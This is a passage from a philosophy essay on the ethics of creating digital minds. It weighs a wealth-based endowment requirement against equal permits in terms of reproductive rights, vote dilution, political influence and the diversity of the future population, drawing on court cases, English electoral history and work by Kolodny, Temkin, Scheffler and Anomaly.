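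In Redhail's case the state only had to stop refusing marriage licences, whereas Mississippi had to do without the money. The Mississippi decision is therefore the closer parallel to Rosa's request for an endowment, but it would help her less than it might seem, because it protected a mother's existing relationship with two children, which the state was trying to end. Rosa has no relationship with the mind she would like to make. She could use Ginsburg's argument if she had raised a mind and the authorities wanted to take it away.

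### Nine children and a probation order

David Oakley, a 34-year-old Wisconsin man, had nine children with four women and was about $25,000 behind on child support, according to Reason's *Banning Fatherhood* (2001). In 1999, as a condition of five years' probation, Judge Fred Hazlewood ordered him to have no more children unless he could show he could support them all. If he broke the condition, he could go to prison for eight years.

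The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the condition by four votes to three in *State v. Oakley* (2001). The majority thought it reasonable because Oakley had refused to pay. He had been convicted three times of intentionally failing to support his children, and the state could have kept him in prison, where he would have had little chance to father any more. A commentator on FindLaw defended the decision for the children's sake, arguing that Oakley had harmed nine people "to whose existence he had given rise" and that a long prison sentence would have prevented him from supporting them.

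Mill would probably have agreed. He thought it legitimate to punish a man for getting drunk if he had already been convicted of violence while drunk, although other people may get drunk if they like.

Justice Ann Walsh Bradley dissented, joined by Chief Justice Shirley Abrahamson and Justice Diane Sykes. According to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2001), she considered the right to have children "a basic human right" and thought the condition was not narrow enough to justify limiting that right. Even Hazlewood had acknowledged that Oakley could not meet the condition. The dissenters warned that the majority had in effect authorised a "credit check" on having children.

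In *State v. David W. Oakley* (2001), the Wisconsin Supreme Court refused Oakley's request to reconsider its decision. He had pointed out that the majority described the condition on his having more children in two ways. Sometimes it said he had to show he could support a new child as well as the nine he had, and sometimes only that he must not intentionally refuse to support them. A man with no money could meet the second requirement but not the first, so the first was a wealth test and the second was closer to a ban on repeating his crime. The court's answer stressed his intentional refusal, which better fits the second description, although the judge's original order had asked for proof of means.

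### What changes without a pregnancy

If Oakley had got a woman pregnant, he could have avoided prison only if she had an abortion or he could prove he had enough money. Legal Momentum, an American women's rights organisation, describes a brief arguing that the order could coerce women into abortions and that it infringed both Oakley's rights and his partner's. She would not have committed any crime. The three dissenters were the only women on the court.

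Like the objection to forced sterilisation, this one does not apply to digital minds, since nobody has to end a pregnancy when the state forbids Rosa to run a file. The physical nature of reproduction also explains much of what went wrong in Württemberg and Wisconsin. The authorities could not control births, so they restricted marriage, and the children were born anyway. A rule about digital minds could directly restrict their creation.

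If only the wealthy could legally create new minds, other people might still make them secretly, perhaps on a computer in a garage. A maker who had broken the law would be reluctant to seek help if the mind was in trouble, and a state that refused to recognise the mind would be punishing it for its maker's poverty. Much like the children born despite the German councils' restrictions, the mind could complain about how the law treated it once it existed.

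Other parts of the judges' reasoning did not depend on physical interference, since neither refusing Redhail a marriage licence nor charging the Mississippi mother a fee involved touching anyone's body. But those cases concerned marriage and keeping one's children, and making a mind that starts life as a competent adult is neither. If American judges did not regard making such a mind as a fundamental right, they would probably ask only whether the rule was rational, as Rehnquist did, and a wealth test would probably survive.

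A legislature would also have better reasons for a wealth test on creating minds than Wisconsin had for its marriage law. An endowment requirement gives money to the minds that people make, whereas Redhail's daughter got nothing when the clerk refused her father a marriage license. Marshall's point that the state had other ways to collect child support is also weaker for digital minds, because people could make them so quickly.

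Powell would have exempted people who have no money. This would have cost Wisconsin little, because Redhail's daughter was already on public assistance. If Rosa were exempt, the mind she created would have nothing unless somebody else paid the 100 units. The marriage cases therefore support her complaint that the law excludes her for being poor, but they don't show that the public must pay for her to create a mind.

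The distinction between people who can't pay and people who won't applies to creating minds too. Suppose Victor persuades his first hundred minds to give back their endowments and then applies to make another hundred. A legislature could refuse him for the reason the majority gave in Oakley's case, that he has failed minds who already exist. It could not refuse Rosa for that reason, because she has never had to support one.

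## Are existing people wronged when their votes are diluted?

Tom does not want to make a mind, but he will have to live under laws that minds made by other people help to pass. If digital minds become citizens, they will presumably vote, and someone who makes a hundred of them may gain a hundred votes for his own side. To prevent this, Bostrom and Shulman think a society must either regulate the creation of minds or modify the principle of one person, one vote. In an earlier paper, they expected that if humans could make any number of exact duplicates of themselves, constitutions would change to stop elections from going to whoever was "willing and able to afford to create the largest number of voting-clones".

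An endowment requirement only sets a price of 100 units for each new voter, which Victor can pay and Tom can't. The votes would be valuable because a majority controls taxes, welfare payments and property law. The 990 could lose their savings through an election without anyone breaking a rule.

Vote dilution is existing voters' loss of political weight when others join them. It is absolute if each vote becomes a smaller share of the total, and relative if one group's voting power grows compared with another's. If every group doubles in size, the dilution is only absolute.

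### What a thousand new voters do

Under both the wealth test and the equal-permit rule, creating new minds cuts each citizen's share of the vote from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. If halving Tom's share wrongs him, then both rules wrong him, so the dilution gives him no reason to prefer equal permits.

Halving Tom's share of the vote does not necessarily halve his influence. We can measure his influence by the chance that he casts the deciding vote, which happens when everyone else splits evenly. Suppose that N other people vote by tossing fair coins. Of the 2^N possible outcomes, N!/((N/2)!)² are even splits, so for large N the chance of one is about √(2/(πN)). This is 2.5% with 1,000 other voters and 1.8% with 2,000, so Tom loses less than a third of his influence when their number doubles. The loss is steeper if voters lean even slightly to one side. If each has a 52% chance of voting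 yes, the same doubling cuts the chance of an even split from 1.1% to 0.4%.

Suppose that every new mind votes as its maker does. Under the wealth test, the ten start with 10 votes in 1,000, or 1%, and end with 1,010 in 2,000, or 50.5%. If they agree with one another, they win every election, however the other 990 vote. Under equal permits, the ten and their ten minds have 20 votes in 2,000, which is still 1%.

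The ten might disagree. If each of them votes by tossing a coin and his hundred minds vote as he does, the 990 can affect the result only when the ten split five to five, which happens about a quarter of the time. The table gives each person's chance of deciding the result, counting the votes of loyal minds as part of their maker's vote.

| | Tom or Rosa | Victor |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone makes a mind | 2.5% | 2.5% |
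| New minds vote independently, under either rule | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| New minds vote with their makers, under equal permits | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| New minds vote with their makers, under the wealth test | 0.6% | 25% |

If the new minds are loyal, equal permits in effect give every citizen two votes in 2,000, which leaves each citizen's influence unchanged, while a wealth test gives Victor about forty times as much influence as Tom, although each still has one vote.

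### How loyal the minds would have to be

Perfect loyalty is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that only some of the new minds are loyal and the rest split evenly, so that their votes cancel out. If all 990 poorer citizens unite against the ten wealthy ones, the ten start 980 votes behind and need more than 980 loyal minds to win. If they have made 1,000 minds, over 98% must be loyal, which would be hard to achieve through gratitude alone.

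If the bond were two-thirds the size, the ten could endow 1,500 minds with their 100,000 units and would need loyalty from only about 65% of them. Tom and Rosa still could not pay that bond. If it were 50 units, each of the 990 could make one mind by spending everything they had, but the ten could make 2,000. If every mind were loyal to its maker, the ten would win by 2,010 votes to 1,980. So a bond that Rosa can afford would let her make a mind but would not protect her vote.

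The 990 are also unlikely to unite. If they split 60–40 against the ten on some question, the ten start only 188 votes behind and could win with 189 loyal minds, about 19% of the thousand. When the 990 are almost evenly divided, a handful of loyal minds is enough. The wealth test is therefore unlikely to let the ten do something that everybody else hates, unless their control over the minds is nearly complete. It is much more likely to let them win the ordinary, close votes that make up most of politics.

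### Births, immigrants and coffee drinkers

When someone turns eighteen and gains the vote, everyone else's share of the vote shrinks slightly, and nobody objects. This is because a citizen is entitled to as much of a vote as anyone else, not to a fixed fraction of the total. If British men had been entitled to keep the share they held in 1917, giving women the vote in 1918 would have wronged them. So if digital minds ought to have a vote at all, Tom is not wronged when his share falls from 1/1,000 to 1/2,000.

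American constitutional law also compares voters with one another. By the 1960s, Alabama had not redrawn its legislative districts for sixty years. Jefferson County, with over 600,000 people, elected one state senator, and so did Lowndes County, with about 15,000. In Reynolds v. Sims (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state violates the right to vote if it substantially dilutes some citizens' votes compared with those of citizens elsewhere in the state. The wealth test seems to meet that standard, since Tom's and Victor's ballots count equally. But the Court has recognised that equally weighted votes can be diluted too. In Thornburg v. Gingles (1986), it considered North Carolina districts that each elected several legislators, where a white majority voting as a bloc could usually defeat black voters' preferred candidates.

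That decision applied a law against racial discrimination, and merely losing elections is not a wrong. A conservative in a liberal city may lose every election and still have no complaint of this kind. If Tom has such a complaint, it must depend on how the majority came about.

One possibility is that the new voters have no right to vote. In an example from Parikh's *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025), a department chairman wants the common room to serve only tea. One colleague agrees with him and three do not, so he expects to lose three to two. He brings three friends to the meeting, claims they have joined the department, and wins five to three. As Parikh says, a voter both expresses a view and dilutes everyone else's vote, and these friends were not entitled to do either.

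But suppose the chairman may hire anyone he likes, and hires three people because they hate coffee. The newcomers have every right to vote and have done nothing wrong, but the three coffee drinkers still have a complaint against the chairman.

Human parents are not like this chairman. They have some influence over their children's opinions, but it takes eighteen years, other people influence the children too, and many of the children rebel. Few parents have children to win elections, and none can buy a hundred of them. Victor may differ from parents in his control over his minds, his reasons for creating them, and his ability to buy as many as he wants.

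Control alone does not wrong other voters. Under equal permits with loyal minds, every citizen controls an extra vote and nobody gains on anybody. (It may wrong the minds, as Ada's case suggested.)

Intent seems to matter more. In 1972 the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, wrote that France could prevent indigenous nationalism in New Caledonia, its Pacific territory, only if people from outside the region became a majority there. The settlers had their own reasons for coming, and nobody controlled their votes. But it is hard to deny that a government wrongs people when it encourages immigration in order to outvote them. A 1998 agreement barred most later arrivals from voting in provincial elections. In 2024 the French parliament moved to let more of them vote, and more than a dozen people died in the unrest that followed.

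Yet suppose Victor makes his hundred minds for company, and they vote with him because they are grateful or like his arguments. Tom's chance of casting the deciding vote is still 0.6%, whatever Victor intended. Tom can blame Victor if Victor planned to outvote him, and if nobody planned it, he can blame the legislature for keeping a rule that lets ten people swamp the rest.

### Landowners who made voters

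Landowners have created extra voters before. For centuries, a man could vote in an English county only if he had an interest in property there, typically land worth forty shillings a year. A landowner could divide one property into many small ones and put each in the name of somebody who would vote as he was told. Contemporaries called these people "faggot voters", after a term for men added to an army's muster roll to make up the numbers. The practice goes back at least to the 1620s. Parliament banned it in 1695 with little success. In the 18th century, some landowners transferred the property just before an election and took it back straight afterwards.

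An endowment requirement resembles this system. Victor gives each mind just enough money to be allowed to exist, just as the landowner gave each voter just enough property to qualify. If his minds are devoted to him, they may return the money after the election, as the voters returned the land.

The landowner's tenants and employees were not obviously wronged by getting a vote, though they may have resented having to use it on his behalf. The other voters in the county were wronged, since each of them had one vote and the landowner controlled as many as he could create by subdividing his land. They were wronged even though every faggot voter met the letter of the law and cast a single ballot. In 1867 and 1884 Parliament denied the vote to people who did not genuinely own the subdivided property, rather than giving them a fraction of a vote. Those already on the register kept their votes until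 they died.

The other remedy was the secret ballot, which Britain introduced in 1872. A landowner who cannot see how his tenants vote cannot easily punish them for voting against him. But a secret ballot would not help with Ada, because if Victor has made her want whatever he wants, she will vote for it even in private. It also doesn't help that modern voters need no property. Britain gave almost all men the vote in 1918, which made it pointless to invent landowners, but universal suffrage is what would make it worthwhile to create minds.

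Denying digital minds the vote might be unfair to them, and American history suggests that it might not protect other voters either. The original U.S. Constitution gave each state seats in the House of Representatives according to its free population plus three-fifths of its slaves. The slaves could not vote, so the clause increased the power of the people who enslaved them. At the Constitutional Convention, Gouverneur Morris objected that a man from Georgia or South Carolina who went to Africa and tore people from their families would get more votes than a Pennsylvanian who regarded the trade with horror. The extra seats also gave slave states extra electoral votes, and many historians think these decided the presidential election of 1800, which Thomas Jefferson won over John Adams by 73 electoral votes to 65.

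The enslaved people were wronged incomparably more than the Pennsylvanian. But he also had a complaint, that his vote was diluted relative to others', because the three-fifths clause let other voters give their own votes more weight by acquiring human beings.

A society could repeat the mistake by accident. In Evenwel v. Abbott (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may draw its legislative districts by total population, which includes residents who cannot vote. Suppose the thousand new minds cannot vote but count as residents. The ten live beside the data centre that runs 990 of the minds, and the other 990 citizens live across the river with the remaining ten minds. Each side has 1,000 residents and elects one representative, so ten voters have as much representation as 990.

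### Equal influence

*Democracy Needs Reach* (Brown, 2026), in an argument about social media, summarises the philosopher Niko Kolodny's explanation of why such arrangements are objectionable. Kolodny distinguishes formal influence, which comes from procedures such as voting, from informal influence, which comes from resources such as wealth and leisure that people can use to inform themselves or to sway others' votes. If Victor can reliably get his way because he is rich, Tom is his inferior, even if they have equal votes. As Kolodny puts it, "influence is influence, whether formal or informal."

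His later book *The Pecking Order* treats equal influence as one of several factors that temper the complaint people might otherwise have about being subordinate to a state. Tom has to obey the law whether he likes it or not, which is easier to accept if the people who made the law had no more say than he did. If Victor has forty times as much say, then Tom is to some extent obeying Victor when he obeys the law.

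On this account, Tom's complaint does not depend on how often he votes or on whether Victor abuses his power. Brown points out that we would not accept a voting system that gave less weight to people who rarely vote, because it would show them unequal consideration. Even if Tom never voted, he could still object to becoming one of the 990 whose opinion no longer matters.

A defender of the wealth test may answer that rich people already have more influence than the rest of us. They buy advertisements, newspapers and, as Brown notes, promotion on social media. Brown also cites research finding that the top 1% of Twitter users got far more attention than everyone else put together. If we tolerate such unequal influence, it is not obvious why we should object when the rich gain more of it by creating minds.

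Brown doesn't think we should put up with it, and proposes that platforms guarantee every verified user a minimum audience for a few political posts each week. But even if political advertising is acceptable, paying to create voters is different. An advertiser has to persuade people who already have votes and who will also hear from the other side. Ada has a vote only because Victor paid for her to exist, and if he designed her to agree with him, nobody else can win her vote. Advertising also usually has diminishing returns, as people tire of the advertisements, but the thousandth loyal mind adds as much to the vote total as the first. Many democracies limit spending on election campaigns even though this restricts freedom of speech, and Bostrom and Shulman suggest that freedom of reproduction may need similar adaptations.

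Kolodny's account also helps with a proposal from Shulman and Bostrom, who worry that digital minds could eventually outnumber humans and vote away their property. They suggest that one protection would be to create a supermajority of digital minds who have good lives and want to uphold the laws that protect humans. This resembles vote-buying, because the minds would be created partly for the way they would vote. But if all 1,000 citizens decided together what those minds should be like, no citizen would gain an advantage over any other. If the ten decided, the other 990 would be relying on them to have chosen well. The joint decision might still be unfair to the minds, or to future citizens who wanted to change the laws, but it would not give Tom the complaint he has against Victor.

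So the wealth test can wrong existing people as voters in a way that the equal-permit rule avoids. This complaint holds only if the new minds have political weight and enough of them side with their makers. If Victor's minds disagreed with him as often as strangers do, Tom would face only the absolute dilution that births also cause.

### One vote among 101

In *Replies*, a response to critics of his book, Kolodny says that when social structures make some people inferior to others, it would be natural either to give everyone equal influence over the structures or to change them so that they give nobody greater power. The equal-permit rule resembles the first remedy, because it gives every citizen an equal part in deciding who joins the electorate. Shulman and Bostrom's idea that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies resembles the second.

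If Victor shares his vote with his hundred minds, each of the 101 holds 1/101 of a vote, and together they cast one vote however loyal the minds are. If all ten do the same, the total stays at 1,000 votes and the ten and their minds hold 1% of it. Tom still has 1/1,000, so he has lost no voting power.

Ada has lost a great deal, because she must obey the same laws as Tom but his vote counts as much as 101 of hers. The Supreme Court struck down a disparity in Alabama's senate that was about 41 to one at its worst. The ten and their minds would make up more than half of the population but have a hundredth of the votes. The weight of Ada's vote would also depend on something she can't control. She would have half a vote under equal permits with vote sharing, and 1/201 of a vote if Victor made another hundred minds next year. We don't make the youngest of nine children share one vote with her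 father and eight siblings. If someone must lose a vote because the family is so large, it should be the father, because he had a choice.

Vote sharing would also give Victor a bad incentive. It would stop him from gaining influence by making loyal minds, but his own vote would shrink by 99% if he made a hundred new minds, so he could keep his influence only by making sure that they agreed with him.

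Bostrom and Shulman hold that two beings who function alike and have the same experiences have the same moral status, however they came to exist. They add that beings of equal status need not always be treated equally. For example, they say the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to discourage people from making more. That is a serious reason, since giving those copies full votes would reward the crime. But the limit is harsh on copies who didn't commit the crime, and the reason doesn't apply to Ada, because Victor made her legally.

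The legislature might say that she can't be worse off for having a small vote, because it would never have let Victor make her with a full one. This is the non-identity argument again, and it is weaker here than when it concerned her endowment. A creator could defend making a child who will be poor, if the child's life is good. Creating someone to be a lesser citizen is much harder to defend, for the same reason that it is hard to defend the couple who sold their son into slavery, though far less is at stake. If being a citizen gives a person a right to an equal vote, she has that right even if the state would otherwise have prevented her from existing.

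Vote sharing also gives Tom more protection than he can reasonably ask for. It protects him from Victor, but also from absolute dilution, against which he had no claim, and it does both by reducing Ada's vote. A limit on how many minds each person may make would protect him from Victor without reducing her vote. Ada could therefore reject vote sharing as an unnecessary burden on her, and a legislature that chose it over such a limit would wrong her to protect Tom.

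The rule makes more sense for the case Shulman and Bostrom described, in which someone makes exact duplicates of herself. If the duplicates are all the same person, giving them one shared vote respects the principle of one person, one vote. But if each is a new person, they have Ada's complaint from the moment they wake up. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether the duplicates are the same person.

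### Counting minds that split and merge

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that a future AI could be a person in the sense that matters to John Rawls's theory of justice, whether or not it can feel anything. It would need the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue its own idea of a good life. They do not think current systems have these capacities. A system that did would be entitled to vote, but they see no clear way to decide how many votes it should have. The principle of one person, one vote assumes that persons are separate and easy to count, as humans nearly always are. But an artificial person might split into any number of identical duplicates, merge them again, or go back to a saved copy of itself.

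Suppose Ada is one mind on the morning of an election, splits into fifty at noon to get through some work, and merges back into one by evening. She gets one vote if officials count her before noon and fifty if they count her just after. Fixing the date of the count in advance would not help much, because she could split the night before.

Officials could instead count everyone who is running at noon and has run separately for a year. But keeping fifty minds running for a year takes computing power, and whoever could pay for it would get fifty votes. This would tie votes to wealth, as Shulman and Bostrom feared.

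Vote sharing handles splitting and merging better than counting minds does. If Ada has one vote and splits into fifty, each has 1/50 of a vote, and if they merge, the fractions add up to one again. Her total voting power stays the same, so officials don't have to decide how many of her there are. Bostrom and Shulman similarly suggest that closely related instances of an AI could share collective rights and responsibilities. They point out that two copies may be more like each other than a human is like herself several decades later.

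But copies that do not merge will grow apart. After twenty years, one of the fifty may have raised a mind of her own and changed her politics, while another has spent the time proving theorems. If each still has 1/50 of a vote, they are in much the same position as Victor's hundred, because they are now different people who share a vote only because of how they were created. So a fair rule would probably let copies share a vote while they are nearly the same, and give them their own votes once they aren't. The change is gradual, but the law would have to choose a date for it, as it does with the voting age. It would also have to limit how many copies could get their own votes, or someone with enough money could create a majority by making copies and waiting.

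Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that such small adjustments will be enough. Rawls thought that people have reason to accept fair terms of cooperation partly because they are roughly equal in power and nobody can dominate everyone else. That may not be true of persons whose numbers are limited only by the available computing power. We also know so little about what would be good for such a person that we can't easily judge which principles it could reasonably reject. This is a problem for the argument that Ada could reject vote sharing, although a mind who cares about the laws would probably want a say in them.

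They ask whether humans and artificial persons might live under separate constitutions and deal with each other somewhat as nations do. Victor's minds would then vote separately and could not dilute Tom's vote. But the two populations would still compete for the same land and electricity, and they would have to settle their disputes. If each population had an equal say in joint decisions, the thousand citizens would count for as much as a million minds. If their say depended on numbers, makers would still have the same reason to make more minds.

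## Is anyone wronged by the makeup of the future population?

Suppose the new minds cannot vote and officials ignore them when drawing electoral districts. Victor can no longer swamp Tom's vote, but Tom may still dislike the change in the people around him. Half of the people he works and argues with will be new minds who take after ten of his fellow citizens, whereas under equal permits that half would take after all thousand. Either way, there are equally many new minds and each starts with 100 units, so any complaint Tom has must be about what the new minds are like.

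Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 citizens speak a dying language and that makers always pass on the languages they speak. Under equal permits, 30 of the new minds will speak it. Under the wealth test, the language reaches the next generation only if at least one of the ten wealthy citizens speaks it. If wealth is unrelated to language, there is about a 74% chance that none of them does and the language dies. The average number of new speakers is still 30, because each wealthy speaker would make a hundred. Speakers of minority languages are often poorer than their neighbours, which makes the language's death more likely.

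The rules alone don't determine how varied the population will be. Victor could make a hundred minds with nothing in common, and a thousand permit holders could all run the same popular file. But if minds usually take after their makers, as children do, the wealth test will usually produce the less varied population.

### Worse, but worse for nobody

Parfit's principle about same-number choices doesn't imply that either population is worse, because the two are equally well off. Anyone who thinks the narrower one is worse needs a reason that doesn't depend on welfare.

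The person-affecting view rules out such reasons. The philosopher Larry Temkin calls its central claim the Slogan. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, he interprets it to mean that an outcome that is worse for nobody cannot be worse in any respect. People often rely on this claim when they argue against equality. If half the people in a world were blind, we could make everyone equal by blinding the rest. Most of us think this would not be better in any respect, since it would help nobody, including those who were already blind.

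Temkin rejects the Slogan anyway, partly because it gives no grounds for condemning a community that uses up its resources, as Parfit's does. Some people respond by limiting the Slogan to choices that don't affect who will exist. That limit would be enough for Tom, because the choice between the wealth test and equal permits does affect who will exist.

Temkin also thinks that the Slogan fails when the same people exist either way. He imagines two afterlives. In the first, saints fare better than sinners. In the second, sinners fare better than saints, but nobody fares worse than in the first. Most people would think the second worse in at least one respect, although it is worse for no one. A defender of the Slogan could deny that desert matters, or add another exemption, which looks arbitrary without further defence. She could also insist that injustice is always bad for somebody, even if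 it harms them in no other way. But then an egalitarian can say the same of inequality, and the Slogan no longer rules anything out. Temkin concludes that some ideals matter beyond their effects on people. *Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan* (2005) defends the Slogan against him and argues that it leaves room for freedom, rights, autonomy and virtue.

If Temkin is right, we can't dismiss Tom's worry just because no one is worse off. But that only removes an objection to the worry. Temkin could appeal to an ideal many people already hold, that people should get what they deserve, whereas Tom needs to appeal to an ideal of variety.

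Suppose a thousand minds will never meet one another or anyone else. In one version, they lead a thousand different good lives. In the other, they are copies of one happy mind, all living the same good life. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of a program contain twice as much experience as one, so the two versions could contain equal amounts of happiness. Many people would still think the second version is a poor use of a thousand lives.

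So variety may count for something. The wealth test is far from that extreme, though, and it is hard to say how much is lost when ten makers replace a thousand. Not all variety is good either, since a population with a few torturers is more varied than one with none. The ideal would have to be variety among good lives, and someone would have to say which lives are good.

Even someone who accepts the ideal can only say that the wealth test makes the future worse, because the ideal, like Parfit's own principle, gives no individual a complaint. To find a victim, we could look at what living people want. On some theories, your life goes better when your desires come true, whether or not you notice. Parfit denied that this holds for every desire. If you want a sick stranger to recover and then forget him, his later recovery does not improve your life. But Temkin thinks any plausible version of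 the theory must count desires bound up with a person's deepest commitments. If Rosa has spent forty years trying to save her grandmother's language, its extinction could be bad for her even if it happens after her death.

### The people who come after us

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asks how you would react if you knew you would live a normal lifespan but an asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after your death. Hardly anyone would be indifferent, although they would not be there to see it. Like Meijers, he thinks that many of our projects depend on there being people after us. The most vulnerable are those that may take a long time to succeed, or that are valuable because they would help many people over a long period. Cancer research fits both descriptions. Yet people happily work on such projects knowing they will be dead before the results come in. Scheffler infers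 that in some respects the survival of other people matters more to us than our own.

Part of Scheffler's explanation is that valuing something nearly always involves wanting it to last, and after our deaths only other people can look after it. Traditions exist for this purpose, and their members can see themselves as looking after values that will later belong to others. We also want to feel that we would have been at home in the future. If our friends, or at least our community, will outlive us, the future looks to Scheffler less like a gathering of strangers and more like "a party one had to leave early".

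He says people do not need biological descendants for this, so digital minds could presumably serve. An essay on Scheffler from IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of technology, suggests that future people must share at least some of our values, aspirations and needs, but need not live exactly as we do.

The wealth test is much less drastic than an asteroid, because the 990 will have successors. A mathematician among them can expect somebody to read her proofs. But a woman compiling a dictionary of Rosa's grandmother's language may well wonder who will use it. (If the citizens also go on having human children, those children may use it, and the worry shrinks.)

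That gives some of the 990 a serious stake in who comes next, but it doesn't by itself give them a claim against anyone. When young people drift away from a church, the old members lose something they love, but the young people haven't wronged them, because everyone is entitled to make up their own mind. If Rosa demanded successors who were certain to share her values, she would be asking to do to them what Victor did to Ada.

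Rosa can more reasonably ask for a fair chance. Victor can create a hundred people who start out with his convictions, while she can't create any. She may still persuade some of them. Ada starts life as a competent adult and could learn the songs quickly if she liked them. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, have lasted for more than two centuries by attracting converts and taking in orphans, though only a handful of them remain. So Rosa's complaint is strongest if the people Victor creates are closed to persuasion, and weak if they are as open to it as most people.

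### Insult and isolation

A more direct complaint would be that the rule insults the living people whose kind it fails to continue. Disability activists have made a similar objection to prenatal testing. *Expressed Ableism* (Campbell and Stramondo 2023) begins with Rebecca Cokley, an American disability rights advocate who has a form of dwarfism. While she was on the operating table giving birth to her second child, the anaesthetist suggested to her obstetrician, without asking her, that they tie her tubes. She later wrote that she took this as one medical authority telling another that she shouldn't have any more children.

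According to the "expressivist objection", parents who test for a disability to avoid having a disabled child send a similar message to disabled people. *Disability, Identity and the "Expressivist Objection"* (Edwards 2004) discusses the standard reply, which compares disability to illness. We try to reduce the number of people who have flu, and nobody thinks this sends a negative message to those who have it.

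That reply is partly right about the wealth test. The endowment ensures that new minds are not poor, and wanting fewer people to be poor doesn't insult poor people. But the languages, beliefs and temperaments of the 990, which are not an illness, may disappear too.

Campbell and Stramondo have other reasons to doubt the standard objection that selecting against disability expresses contempt. If it means that parents are trying to communicate contempt, it is nearly always false. If it means that their choice reveals contempt, it is sometimes true, but many parents are worried about money or about how their child will manage after they die. Where there is contempt, it is a bigger problem than the evidence of it. The objection could also mean that the act is insulting whatever the parents' motives, as many people think displaying a swastika is. Campbell and Stramondo are not convinced that selecting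 against disability has such a settled meaning. The wealth test doesn't seem to have one either, since the legislature can say that it wanted to protect the welfare budget and give new minds a decent start.

They put more weight on consequences. People who believe that others look down on them may lose self-respect or withdraw from social life, and these effects are bad even if the belief is mistaken. Deborah Kent, a writer blind since birth, describes listening in silence while her husband telephoned her parents to celebrate that their baby could see, a memory that still made her feel alone. One objection to blaming parents for such effects is that each couple's choice adds almost nothing to the general stigma. A legislature can't use this excuse, because a single statute excludes all 990. Campbell and Stramondo note that other scholars also think the expressivist argument is stronger against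 laws than against parents.

It isn't obvious that an insulting judgement wrongs the people it is about. *Disability, Relational Equality, and the Expressivist Objection* argues that the expressivist objection needs to explain why it does, and finds an explanation, with important limitations, in the idea that equality is a matter of how people relate to one another. *Prenatal Testing for Selection against Disabilities* (Mahowald 2007) considers the objection valid but its conclusion questionable, and rejects the reply that selection concerns fetuses and not people who have been born. The corresponding reply here would be that the rule excludes only possible minds and so can't be a comment on Rosa.

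But if the insult lies in how citizens stand in relation to one another, it has little to do with the makeup of the population. Suppose the legislature chose ten citizens by lottery and paid for each of them to make a hundred minds. The next generation would be just as narrow, and nobody would feel insulted. The wealth test insults people by excluding them for being poor, which is the complaint Rosa and Tom already had.

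Isolation is a different complaint, because the lottery would cause it too. Campbell and Stramondo mention that when parents select against a disability, the disabled people who remain may lose support. If no new mind speaks Rosa's language, the radio station will close, and she may have nobody to talk to when she is old. She would have existed under either rule, so the non-identity problem doesn't apply to her complaint.

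Critics of sex selection worry about both insult and isolation. Parents insult women if they choose a son because they think girls are worth less, but a couple with three sons who choose a daughter are not insulting men. Whatever the parents' motives, though, many such choices together can do harm. Around 2010, parents in China were having about 118 boys for every 100 girls, compared with a natural ratio of about 105. Many of those boys will never find a wife. Most of them would probably have existed even if other couples had chosen differently, so they can say that other people's choices left them worse off.

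This kind of harm is not always a wrong. Nobody owes Rosa people to talk to, just as nobody owes the baker customers. But many governments fund schools and broadcasts in minority languages, which suggests that a society may owe its minorities something. If so, the legislature could meet that duty without giving Rosa a permit, by paying for the radio station or for lessons for any of Victor's minds who wanted them.

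### Who decides what a good population is?

Anomaly treats the genes and culture of the next generation as a public good, meaning that everyone can enjoy the benefits at once and excluding anyone is too hard. A child who inherits resistance to tuberculosis protects the people she might otherwise have infected. Parents do not usually consider such effects when they decide whether to have children, so their separate choices may produce a population that few people would have chosen.

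Variety among digital minds could be a public good in this sense. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could experiment on copies of a digital mind to find its psychological weaknesses, then use the perfected attack on all the other copies. A fraud that fooled Ada would fool every mind who shared her file. If those minds ran the banks, Tom would be in trouble too, so he has his own reason to want variety, even if he doesn't think it good in itself. This is a reason to worry about anyone who makes many copies, and about a thousand permit holders who all choose the same file.

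A public good isn't necessarily desirable. Anomaly's example is a potato garden on Pluto, which would be open to everyone but which almost nobody wants. So someone has to say which traits are worth having. Anomaly quotes John Rawls, who says that a society should at least preserve the general level of natural abilities and prevent serious defects from spreading. Anomaly himself worries that people with favourable genes and the means to bring up children well are having relatively few of them.

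A defender of the wealth test could use this argument to claim that the ten are rich because they are clever and hard-working, and that everyone benefits if more minds take after them. But Anomaly himself says that wealth is only loosely correlated with socially beneficial traits, and in the example, Victor may have inherited his 12,000 units.

The argument also has a terrible history. In the 20th century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws. Legislators who rank people by their fitness to reproduce are likely to favour people like themselves. Anomaly recounts, for example, that the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that punished certain crimes with sterilisation but exempted white-collar ones.

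Anomaly thinks the early eugenicists often had plausible moral principles and went wrong because they relied on weak evidence, some of it tainted by racial prejudice. He would begin with a presumption of reproductive liberty and rely mostly on information and social norms. He is cautious about going further because genetics is a young science, people have a right to control their own reproduction, and officials are often ignorant and have bad incentives. Even so, he would keep temporary involuntary sterilisation available as a last resort. Some of his own evidence should also be treated with caution. He relies on research into intelligence and birth rates, and he cites Richard Lynn, a psychologist who argued that races differ in inherited intelligence. Ulster University withdrew Lynn's emeritus title in 2018.

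Digital minds would be a good test of his diagnosis. Their makers might know exactly which traits a file will produce, so much of the bad science would disappear. But a government that could reliably make a thousand clever, healthy and obedient citizens is more frightening than one that tries and fails, which suggests that bad science was not the main thing wrong with eugenics. The government's mistake would be to think that it may decide for everyone what sort of people there should be.

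Under the wealth test, the ten would decide much of the makeup of the future population, even if none of them intended to. Equal permits would give each citizen an equal part in shaping the next generation, and no official would have to rank anybody's traits. That is a considerable advantage, but it doesn't guarantee a good result. Anomaly imagines parents who each raise their son's testosterone slightly above average to make him more assertive. None of the boys gains an edge, and everyone has to live with more violence. A thousand permit holders could cause a similar problem if each made a mind meant to bargain a little harder than the rest. Victor has some reason to avoid this, since his hundred minds would have to bargain with one another.

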